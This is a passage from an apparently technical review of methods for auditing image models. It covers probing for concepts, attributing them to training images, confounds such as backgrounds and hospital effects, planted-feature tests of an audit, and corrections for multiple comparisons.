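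For the "snakes" concept, they used ImageNet's 17 snake classes. They fitted the probes on 4,374 images, half of them snakes, and tested them on 170 others. For high-low frequencies, the positive examples were the photographs that most strongly activated the detectors Schubert and colleagues had found in InceptionV1. They fitted these probes on 362 images and tested them on only 20.

They then used TRAK to score how much each training image $z$ contributed to the probe's predictions, and averaged the scores over the validation images $V$:

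$$\tau_c(z)=\frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{x\in V}\tau(x,z).$$

TRAK requires a label for every image, so one of the trained probes supplied the labels. The highest-scoring images looked sensible. For snakes, they showed whole snakes for the deeper layers and snake-like textures for an earlier one. For high-low frequencies, they included pomegranate seeds against a flat background and stitching beside the smooth surface of a baseball. However, some of the lowest-scoring images also contained transitions between detailed and smooth areas.

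Next, the researchers removed the 100, 1,000 or 10,000 highest-scoring images, retrained the networks and fitted new probes to the layer where the two concepts had been easiest to detect on average. Removing the images did not change the probes' accuracy for either concept. This was true even when the probes could use only a few of the layer's activations, although the researchers had expected removal to matter more in that case. They conclude that learning a concept is diffuse, meaning that it draws on many examples rather than depending on a few special ones.

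### Does unchanged accuracy mean diffuse learning?

The result rules out the possibility that the probes work only because the network trained on a hundred or so special images. But it is weaker evidence for diffuse learning than it appears.

The main problem is that Konz and colleagues removed images from the network's training set but not from the probe's, so each new probe could still learn from all 2,187 snake photographs. A network that has never trained on a snake may have features for scales, curves and leaf litter, which a probe can combine into a good snake detector. Unchanged accuracy therefore shows only that the layer still contains enough information to recognise snakes, and removing the images may have changed how the network represents snakes or uses that information.

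The paper also doesn't report how many of the removed images were snakes. The largest removal took out about 8% of the training set, which is more than four times the number of snake photographs in the set. If it included nearly all of those photographs, the network didn't need them to make snakes recognisable. Most of them were still in the training set if it included only a few hundred. Only the second case resembles diffuse learning from examples of the concept, and the experiment still wouldn't show how many examples are needed.

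Averaging over all the validation images makes it hard to guess which case applies, because only about 85 of the roughly 5,000 show snakes. The average score may mostly reflect how much a training image helps the probe recognise that a picture contains *no* snake. An average over the snake pictures alone would have been a better guide to which training images to remove.

For high-low frequencies, the test set is too small to reveal a moderate loss of accuracy. With 20 images, each one accounts for five percentage points of accuracy, and if the true accuracy is 85%, the standard error is eight points. The researchers attribute the identical scores at different removal sizes to the small test set. In a separate check, also with only 20 test images, probes could distinguish high-low frequency images from pictures of ordinary boundaries with about 75–90% accuracy, so the concept is probably more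 than the presence of an edge.

The study has no control in which random images were removed. Such a control would show whether a drop in accuracy came from the smaller training set, so it matters less than usual here because accuracy didn't drop. Removing all 17 snake classes would have been more useful. If accuracy had still stayed the same, it would have been clear that this measurement can't trace the concept to snake photographs.

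The conclusion may still be right, because the attribution scores were similar for most examples of each concept, as diffuse learning would predict, and many ordinary photographs contain a transition from fine to smooth texture. Individual predictions are much easier to change by removing images. *Datamodels* (2022) estimates that for about half of CIFAR-10's test images, removing 250 or fewer training images would make the model misclassify the image on average. For a fifth of them, removing fewer than 40 would be enough. When the researchers checked these estimates for 300 test images by removing the training images and retraining, the model misclassified over 90% of them.

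Image generators can also be sensitive to the removal of a small share of their training images. In *Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models by Unlearning Synthesized Images* (2024), retraining without 500 of the 118,287 training images visibly changed the picture the model generated from the same prompt and noise.

These findings are compatible with diffuse concepts, because the researchers chose a different set of images to remove for each prediction. A model retrained without the few photographs that help it classify one unusual frog can still recognise frogs in general. A copyright tag that occurs in a few hundred images probably falls between these two cases, so the snake result does not imply that removing those images will have no effect.

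### Group effects are not sums of single effects

In the previous section's ridge regression example, ten identical training points carried all the information about one input. The example shows how redundancy can hide a source's role. The table compares the fall in the prediction estimated by influence functions, which is the sum of the removed copies' scores, with the actual fall after refitting.

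| Copies removed | Sum of influence estimates | Actual fall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.007 | 0.008 |
| 5 | 0.036 | 0.070 |
| 9 | 0.064 | 0.53 |
| 10 | 0.071 | 2.93 |

Removing nine of ten copies of an image may change a model only slightly, because the remaining copy can still have most of the effect of all ten. An auditor who removed nine-tenths of a source and saw only a small change could therefore badly underestimate the whole source's effect.

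Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, derive a formula for this case. If $I$ is the estimated effect of removing one copy, removing $m$ copies has an effect of about

$$\frac{m\,I}{1-m\,h},$$

where $h$ measures how much of the model's information in that direction comes from one copy. Here $I=0.0071$ and $h=4/41$. With all ten copies removed, the denominator is $1/41$, so the actual effect is 41 times the sum. The denominator is small when few of the remaining images carry the same information as the removed ones, so a source that is the only one to show a concept is where adding up scores fails most.

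The sums did better on real data than this example suggests. Koh and colleagues built 1,700 groups of training examples for each of five datasets, with each group containing 0.25% to 25% of the data, and retrained a logistic regression without each group. The sums were often far smaller than the actual effects, but they ranked the groups in nearly the right order, with correlations of 0.89 to 0.99. The researchers also constructed artificial data in which the sum and the actual effect have opposite signs, so a good ranking isn't guaranteed. They leave open whether the ranking holds up for neural networks.

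*Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) adds a term to the sum for each pair of images, to account for overlap between near-duplicates. This should help when there are a few copies, but it may not be enough when the effect appears only after the last of many copies is removed.

Removing a whole source is a stronger test than removing single images. A watermark, a camera fault or a habit of framing recurs in most of a source's images, so the model can probably learn it without any one of them. The number of images from a source is not a reliable guide to its influence. In one of Koh and colleagues' text datasets, the number of examples a crowdworker wrote did not predict that worker's influence on the model.

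Two sources can also substitute for each other. If two websites put the same agency's watermark on their horse photographs, the concept may disappear only when the auditor removes both websites' images. The auditor can test for this by starting from a training set without any watermarked images and adding back each website's images separately. If the concept returns with either website, each is sufficient but neither is necessary. Reporting only that removing one website had no effect would be correct but misleading.

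### Sex in the gorilla model

The study by Nolting and colleagues connects detection, use and origin more closely than any other study of a visual concept covered here. It is based on 45,232 cropped pictures of western lowland gorillas, whose identity, age and sex experts had recorded. The sex probe used only the adults:

| | Silverbacks | Blackbacks | Adult females |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals for fitting the probe | 10 | 5 | 31 |
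| Animals for testing it | 6 | 6 | 9 |

The probe reached an AUROC of 0.91 on unseen animals. When trained on only one picture of each of the 46 training animals, it still separated the sexes well in the middle and later layers, and this held across 32 random choices of pictures.

In the steering experiment described earlier, the match for each test picture was the animal that appeared most often among the five most similar pictures of other gorillas. The researchers defined a normal range by the distances between unmodified pictures and their nearest neighbours. At the steering strength that changed the sex of the match for 24% of the pictures, fewer than 1% left this range. The effect is therefore unlikely to come from general damage to the representation.

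Blackbacks are over-represented fourfold among the pictures used to fit the probe, but removing any one animal's pictures and refitting changed the AUROC by at most 0.016. The researchers conclude that the concept is redundantly encoded across the population.

Removing one blackback leaves four others, so the experiment can't show whether the probe needs blackbacks as a group. Removing all five together and comparing the result with removing five random males would test this. It would take seconds, since it only requires refitting a linear classifier. The small changes are also unsurprising given that 46 pictures are enough to find the direction. If the activations already separate the sexes clearly, a probe needs little data, and most of its training pictures can be removed with little effect, however the model was trained.

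More seriously, refitting the probe can't trace a concept that the original DINOv3 already contained, or explain what the gorilla training changed. The cosine similarity between the original and adapted models' sex directions fell from about 0.95 in the first layer to 0.25 in the last. To find out which gorilla pictures caused this change, an auditor could start from the original DINOv3 weights and repeat the gorilla training without the blackbacks. Tracing the concept itself would require repeating the pretraining, which most auditors can't afford.

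Heatmaps for the probe's predictions mostly highlighted faces and body parts that differ between the sexes. In pictures of females nursing an infant, they often highlighted the infant too. The probe may therefore treat an infant as a sign that the adult is female. That would usually be correct, but it wouldn't help with females that have no young. The heatmaps alone can't show whether the probe relies on infants. The researchers note that the heatmaps for a test picture look alike whichever training picture it is paired with, because the activations of different pictures are so similar. Agreement among many heatmaps is therefore not independent evidence. To test whether the probe relies on infants, the auditor could mask them in its training pictures, refit it, and check whether the infants in the test pictures still affect its score.

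The researchers also chose the concept beforehand and had labels for it. For an unexplained unit, the auditor can instead take labels from the unit's own activations, as when comparing checkpoints.

### Removing data from an earlier stage of training

For smaller models, it is possible to repeat the pretraining. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *A Data-Based Perspective on Transfer Learning*, pretrained 7,540 networks on ImageNet, each without a random selection of classes, and then trained a final layer on CIFAR-10. For each ImageNet class $C$ and each CIFAR-10 image $t$, they compared the networks that had trained on the class with those that had not:

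$$\text{Infl}[C\to t]=\mathbb{E}\big[f(t)\mid C\text{ included}\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[f(t)\mid C\text{ excluded}\big],$$

where $f(t)$ is the probability of the correct label.

Many classes were removed at once because similar classes can stand in for each other. ImageNet has more than 100 dog breeds, so removing one might change nothing, while removing all of them could change what the network learns about dogs. This design also requires training fewer networks, since each one provides information about every class. An auditor could use the same design to test suspected websites. If 60 models were each trained without a random half of 20 websites, each website would be missing from about 30 models.

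To check the estimates, Jain and colleagues removed the most helpful classes. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell much further than when they removed random classes. Removing the most harmful classes raised accuracy from 81.2% to 83.6%.

One of their examples comes close to what an auditor needs. The final model often mistook a certain picture of a dog for a horse, and the influence scores pointed to ImageNet's "sorrel horse" class. When the researchers removed that class and repeated both stages of training, the model gave the correct answer more often over 20 runs. The mistake therefore came partly from images used in the first stage. But the experiment doesn't show which property of those images was responsible, because removing the class removed the horses, their backgrounds and any copyright tags together.

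Sometimes a shortcut originates in pretraining and fine-tuning together. *ModelDiff* (2022) compared bird classifiers pretrained on ImageNet with classifiers trained from scratch on the same Waterbirds pictures. Pretraining made the classifiers depend less on the colour yellow but introduced a dependence on human faces. Waterbirds pictures with faces in the background strongly influenced the predictions for other pictures with faces, but only in the pretrained models. Removing those pictures might eliminate the dependence on faces, but so might skipping the pretraining. An auditor who tried only one of these experiments could wrongly conclude that the shortcut came from a single stage.

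## Telling the concept apart from things that occur with it

Removing a website's photographs removes the watermark along with everything else the photographs share, and any of these shared features could explain the result. Confounds like this can arise at every step of an audit, and the right control depends on what the auditor wants to claim.

| Claim | What could produce the result instead | Control |
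|---|---|---|
| The model contains the concept | The probe reads something that goes with the concept, such as the background | Hold out whole sources, or hide the background |
| | The same animals, patients or places appear in the training and test images | Hold out whole individuals and places |
| | The information is in the pixels, and any network would pass it on | Fit the same probe to a model with random weights |
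| | Luck, after thousands of tests | Correct for the number of tests and confirm on fresh data |
| The model uses the concept | The edit changes a second concept too | Image pairs that differ in one concept only |
| These images produced the concept | Two features always arrive together from one source | Mask one of them and retrain |
| | The concept came from pretraining or from the training objective | Test earlier checkpoints, or change the objective and keep the images |
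| Any of these | The method reports something whatever the model has learned | Plant a concept of known origin, and audit a second model without it |

### Polar bears and their zoos

In the polar bear pictures that Nolting and colleagues examined, two zoos contributed only females, so a probe can use the enclosure to predict a bear's sex. Even when one bear is held out for testing, the probe may have trained on other females in front of the same wall, which is why the researchers also held out a whole zoo. But AUROC can't be computed for a zoo with only females, because it compares males with females. The reported peak AUROC of 1.0 came from a test set of two bears, which must have been one male and one female.

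If the scores for each bear's pictures are averaged into one, two bears allow only one comparison, so the AUROC is either 0 or 1, and a worthless probe gets 1 half the time. The researchers also report the best result across the model's layers, which makes a 1 by chance more likely. Scoring every picture separately produces many more comparisons, but they are all between the same two animals, and a probe could separate those perfectly using a scar or dirty fur.

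With $m$ males and $f$ females, a worthless probe ranks every male above every female with probability

$$\frac{1}{\binom{m+f}{m}}.$$

The probability of getting a perfect score by chance is 1 in 2 with one bear of each sex, 1 in 20 with three of each, and 1 in 70 with four of each. A few more bears from mixed zoos would therefore make a perfect score much more convincing.

The same researchers fitted a probe to predict sex from pictures of 30 wild jaguars, eight of them male. It reached a peak AUROC of 0.864 when tested by leaving out one animal at a time. If photographers tend to meet the females along the same stretch of river, this probe has the same weakness.

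### Jaguars with the jaguar removed

*Are We Recognizing the Jaguar or Its Background?* (Rueda-Toicen, Martin and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the background reveals in nearly the same set of pictures. The task was to recognise individual jaguars, whose spots are unique. The researchers compared each of 371 test photographs with the other 370. A good model should rank photographs of the same animal first.

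They made two versions of each photograph, one with only the jaguar and one with only the background. Blacking out the jaguar would leave a jaguar-shaped hole that still shows its outline and pose, so they had an image generator fill the hole with plausible scenery. They then computed

$$\text{BG/FG}=\frac{\text{mAP on backgrounds}}{\text{mAP on jaguars}},$$

where mAP is mean average precision, averaged so that every jaguar counts equally. At a ratio of 1, the background identifies the jaguar as well as the jaguar itself does. These are five of the 16 models:

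| Model | mAP on full photographs | BG/FG |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 (class token) | 0.298 | 0.77 |
| MiewID-MSv2 | 0.297 | 0.52 |
| I-JEPA | 0.238 | 1.17 |
| ResNet50 | 0.218 | 0.90 |
| EfficientNetV2-M | 0.200 | 1.03 |

Four of the 16 models have a ratio of 1.00 or more, although the paper's text counts three of 14. DINOv3 and MiewID-MSv2 are almost equally accurate on full photographs but have considerably different ratios, so an auditor couldn't have found this difference from accuracy. MiewID-MSv2 has the same architecture as EfficientNetV2-M but was trained on wildlife pictures, which suggests that the training data explains much of the gap between them.

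The ratio can exaggerate the problem for weak models. Even a random ranking gets a small positive mAP, so a model that recognises nothing in either version has a ratio of about 1. The four models with the highest ratios all scored below 0.24 on full photographs. A high ratio also shows only that the model can identify a jaguar from the background when the jaguar is missing. To find out whether the model uses the background when the jaguar is visible, an auditor could paste the same jaguar into different scenes and check whether the model's matches change.

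The background may help match photographs of the same jaguar partly because of how the researchers chose the pictures. They removed near-duplicates by comparing cutouts of the animals, so two photographs from the same sighting could both stay in the test set if the jaguar had changed its pose. The shared scenery would then reveal the match. Keeping only matches from different days or places would prevent this.

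### Race in X-rays

*Reading Race* (Gichoya and colleagues, 2021) found that networks could predict a patient's recorded race from medical images. The AUROC was 0.91 for limb X-rays, 0.92 for neck X-rays, and 0.96 for whole chest CT scans. Radiologists can't do this, or at least aren't trained to, so the concept was unexpected and unexplained.

The researchers checked whether the result held at other hospitals and with other kinds of scan. They also tested whether differences in body build or in the mix of diseases could explain it, and concluded that these differences could not. But testing explanations one at a time can miss the combined effect of several weak clues. About 31 independent, normally distributed clues that each predict race with an AUROC of 0.60 would together reach 0.92. That many independent clues may be implausible, but a few stronger ones would be enough.

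Another possible confound is how the X-ray was taken, including the machine, the exposure, the patient's position and the processing software. If these vary with race because different groups of patients go to different hospitals or departments, a network could predict race without detecting anything in the body. Testing at a second hospital rules this out only if the settings are related to race differently there. Medical image files often record such settings, so an auditor can try to predict race from them alone, and then repeat the image test on patients whose X-rays were taken with the same settings.

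The study also claimed that networks trained to detect disease probably use race in their decisions. Its evidence was that a disease network's features could be reused to predict race. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection* (2021) examines this evidence. A probe of this kind can't show that the network uses race or, on its own, that the network learned about race from its training. Suppose the probe scores 0.85 on the disease network and 0.82 on a copy with random weights. Nearly all of the result then comes from information that passes through any network of this design. A larger gap would be evidence that training made race easier to predict from the features.

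### Edits that change two things at once

*Shortcut Detection with Variational Autoencoders* (Müller, Roschmann and colleagues, 2023) trained a network to compress each picture into 10 or 32 numbers and redraw the picture from them. The training encourages each number to describe a separate property. In a collection of chest X-rays, one number captured the patient's position, since patients with COVID-19 appeared closer to the scanner than the others. But changing that number also changed how the lungs looked. If an auditor edited pictures this way and a classifier's COVID-19 score rose, either change could be responsible.

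The auditor needs all four combinations to separate them. In this invented example, the numbers are average COVID-19 scores:

| | Healthy lungs | Affected lungs |
|---|---|---|
| Patient further away | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| Patient closer | 0.15 | 0.52 |

The combined edit raises the score from 0.10 to 0.52. Moving the patient closer accounts for only 0.05 to 0.07 of the increase, and the change to the lungs accounts for most of the rest. Comparing the edit with random directions wouldn't have revealed the problem, because a random direction usually changes neither property much.

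If an image generator can't produce the four versions, the auditor can use real pictures and compare accuracy across the combinations. Delzer and Bender did this for tissue images from two hospitals whose stains have different colours. In one version of their training data, 98% of the healthy images came from one hospital and 98% of the cancer images from the other. The network reached 99% accuracy on validation images with the same imbalance. On test images in which all four combinations were equally common, its accuracy was 55.3% overall and 9.2% on the worst combination. The network therefore relied on something that differs between the hospitals. Colour is the obvious candidate, but an auditor would need to recolour the images to separate its effect from that of other differences in equipment.

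### Features that always arrive together

Suppose every photograph from a website has a watermark and a white backdrop, and no other photograph has either. Counting images, computing influence scores and retraining without the website will all give the same results for both features, because both appear in exactly the same images. To separate the two, the auditor has to change the data, for example by masking the watermark in every photograph and leaving the backdrop.

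A handful of exceptions may not be enough to separate the features. Most of Delzer and Bender's tests used training sets of 800 images, with only eight in each rare combination. In one test, the network had to classify the brightness of a small square, but the background's brightness nearly always predicted the answer. The network classified all its training images correctly, including the exceptions, but on new images its accuracy for the worst combination was 1.8%. It had apparently memorised the exceptions and kept relying on the background.

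A network doesn't necessarily rely on the feature that best predicts the label. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) generated images of a circle and a square whose colours each predicted the label imperfectly. When both colours were right 90% of the time, a ResNet-18 relied more on the larger shape. When the circle was four times the size of the square, the network relied more on the circle even if its colour was the less reliable predictor. In simpler tests without images, this kind of bias was small in linear models and grew with the number of layers.

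Even if a watermark and a backdrop are equally common in a website's photographs, a network may learn mainly the backdrop because it fills more of the picture. The photographs then explain why the network could learn either feature, but its bias toward large features determined which one it learned.

The training procedure can also change what a model learns, even when the photographs stay the same. A jaguar's spots differ between its left and right sides, so a mirrored photograph shows markings that no real jaguar has. Rueda-Toicen and colleagues trained two models identically, except that they randomly mirrored photographs for one of them. Mirroring lowered mAP from 0.716 to 0.632 for matching photographs of the same side, but made little difference for matching opposite sides (0.477 without mirroring and 0.490 with it). An auditor would not find the cause of the drop by searching the photographs.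 However, the comparison seems to rest on one run of each model, and a similar model in the same study varied between 0.513 and 0.633 on opposite sides depending on the random seed, so repeated runs are needed to confirm the drop.

Pretraining is harder to rule out because an auditor may not have the earlier model. The gorilla study could rule it out only because the original DINOv3 was available for comparison.

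### Can explanations reveal a shortcut nobody suspects?

In most of the cases above, someone already suspected that the model relied on the background or the hospital. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tests whether explanations help people who have no such suspicion.

They planted one of three features in the training images of a single class: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes, or a blurred background. The images were X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. To check that a model had learned the planted feature, they added it to images that the model had not assigned to class $j$, and computed

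$$\text{spurious score}=P\big(\text{prediction with the feature}=j\;\big|\;\text{prediction without it}\neq j\big).$$

If adding the tag changes the prediction to $j$ for 180 of 200 such images, the score is 0.90. The researchers counted a model as reliant on the feature if it scored above 0.85, and as normal if it scored below 0.1 for all three features and every class.

They then compared heatmaps from the two kinds of model using SSIM, a measure of visual similarity that is 1 for identical pictures. The "ideal" heatmap highlights only the tag. These are the results for hand X-rays with a tag:

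| Heatmaps compared | Three gradient methods | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|
| Reliant model on tagged images, and the ideal | 0.65–0.67 | 0.81 |
| Normal model on tagged images, and the ideal | 0.46–0.56 | 0.61 |
| Reliant and normal model on images without a tag | 0.35–0.39 | 0.75 |

In the second row, heatmaps from normal models also highlighted the tag, so a highlighted tag can be a false alarm. An auditor who finds one still has to remove the tag and see whether the prediction changes. None of the methods worked reliably for the blurred background, even when the researchers knew about it.

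The last row represents an auditor who doesn't know about the tag and happens to look only at images without one. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the heatmaps wouldn't reveal the problem. But they count a similarity below 0.4 as weak, and three of the four methods scored below that, so the heatmaps from those methods did differ. The heatmaps of two normal models might differ just as much, and comparing them would show how much of the difference comes from the tag. An auditor with only one model couldn't make either comparison.

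*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), a follow-up, reports that some explanations may be effective at detecting unknown shortcuts. Its method also depends on comparing models that rely on a shortcut with models that don't.

In the more practical test, 200 people rated whether they would recommend a dog breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half of them had trained a machine learning model. Only some had been warned about possible shortcuts. The table gives median ratings.

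| Explanation shown | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Reliant model, no warning | Reliant model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Without a warning, people who saw an explanation rated the reliant model 3, and people who saw none rated it 4. The explanations may have raised some doubt, but not enough for people to reject the model. The influential training images raised just as much doubt about the normal model. Only people who had both a warning and TCAV scores clearly rejected the reliant model, and TCAV can only score concepts that somebody has already named.

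These explanations can therefore fairly be called "ineffective" at getting people to reject a faulty model, but that word is too strong for the weaker aim of making people suspicious of it. The study didn't test methods that extract candidate concepts from activations, so its results don't carry over directly to sparse autoencoders.

Delzer and Bender report a similar difficulty with clustering heatmaps. Their April 2026 study mainly compares ways to repair models and doesn't repeat the experiments of Adebayo and colleagues. They used SpRAy to identify which training images contained the shortcut, but got no usable labels for four of nine dataset versions. For some of the others, they found suitable clusters only after extensive tuning, and they question whether someone who didn't already know the shortcut could have found them.

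The repairs were more successful. The best method overall generates edited pictures and has a judge correct their labels. It had the highest average accuracy across the four combinations in six of the nine versions, and raised it from 51.1% to 94.5% in one of them. However, the judge was another model trained on data without the shortcut, which an auditor wouldn't normally have. For most datasets, the validation set contained only two images of each rare combination, so the measured accuracy for that combination could only be 0, 50 or 100%. The researchers attribute some odd results to this, such as repairs that worked better with SpRAy's imperfect labels than with the correct ones.

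Screening the data can sometimes reveal a shortcut that nobody suspected. Müller and colleagues ranked their compressed numbers by how well they separated the classes and had a person look at the top three. In a set of lemon photographs, this revealed that close-ups were associated with bad lemons, which nobody had reported as far as they knew. The other five datasets had known shortcuts, so they are weaker evidence that the method can discover new ones. The method can show that the data contains a shortcut, but not that a given model has learned it.

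### Planting a concept to test the audit

An auditor can use planted features to measure how often their own procedure succeeds.

1. Have a colleague add a mark to some training images of one class, keep a list of them, and retrain the model.
2. Have the colleague train a second model on the same images without the mark.
3. Use the spurious score to confirm that only the first model relies on the mark.
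4. Audit both models without knowing which is which or what the mark looks like.
5. Compare the findings with the colleague's list.

If the auditor repeats this with 20 different marks and finds 14, the procedure detects about 70% of marks of this kind. Any mark the auditor reports as planted in the second models is a false alarm. Because the colleague knows which images received the mark, the same test also shows whether attribution picks out the right ones.

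The result depends heavily on the choice of mark. Hermann and colleagues' results suggest that large features, such as Bacha and George's red square, are especially easy for networks to learn. Faint, rare and movable marks give a better idea of what the audit would miss in practice.

### Ten thousand candidates

Suppose an auditor tests 10,000 candidate units for a link with a particular website, using a test with a 1% false-positive rate. About 100 units will test positive even if none has a real link. If 50 units do have a link and the test detects 80% of them, the auditor gets 40 real findings and about 100 false positives, so more than two-thirds of the units it flags have no real link.

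The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. With 10,000 units, keeping the chance of any false alarm below 5% means accepting only units with a p-value below $0.05/10{,}000=0.000005$. Holm's version gives the same guarantee and accepts at least as many units. It sorts the $n$ p-values from small to large, compares the smallest with $0.05/n$, the next with $0.05/(n-1)$, and so on, and stops at the first p-value that misses its threshold.

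Rueda-Toicen and colleagues compared training methods for jaguar recognition, and most of the apparent differences were not statistically significant after Holm's correction. For example, one method had a mean average precision of 0.483 and its closest variant 0.469, but the corrected test didn't support a difference.

For a list of units to inspect, avoiding every false alarm is stricter than necessary. The Benjamini–Hochberg method instead limits the expected share of false alarms to a chosen level $q$. It finds the largest $k$ for which

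$$p_{(k)}\le\frac{kq}{n},$$

where $p_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th smallest p-value, and accepts the first $k$ units. With $q=0.1$ and 10,000 tests, the limit for the 60th unit is 0.0006. If its p-value is 0.0005 and no later unit passes, the auditor accepts 60 units and should expect no more than about six to be wrong. This guarantee holds for independent tests and for some kinds of dependence.

Correcting for multiple comparisons can't make up for a lack of independent examples. With four male and nine female polar bears, a unit unrelated to sex has a 1 in 715 chance of ranking every male above every female. Among 10,000 such units, about 14 would separate the sexes perfectly. The smallest p-value this test can give is about 0.0014, which is far too large to be significant after a Bonferroni correction. The test has to treat each bear as one example, because an auditor who treated the 138,363 pictures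 as independent would get tiny p-values for those 14 units and accept them all.

A new dataset is often the most practical solution. If the auditor retests the 140 units from the first example on new images at the same 1% rate, about one false alarm and 32 of the 40 real findings will remain. The auditor has to finalize the units, their descriptions and the cut-offs before looking at the new images. The images should also come from different sources, because new pictures from the same zoos would reproduce the link between the enclosure and the bears' sex.
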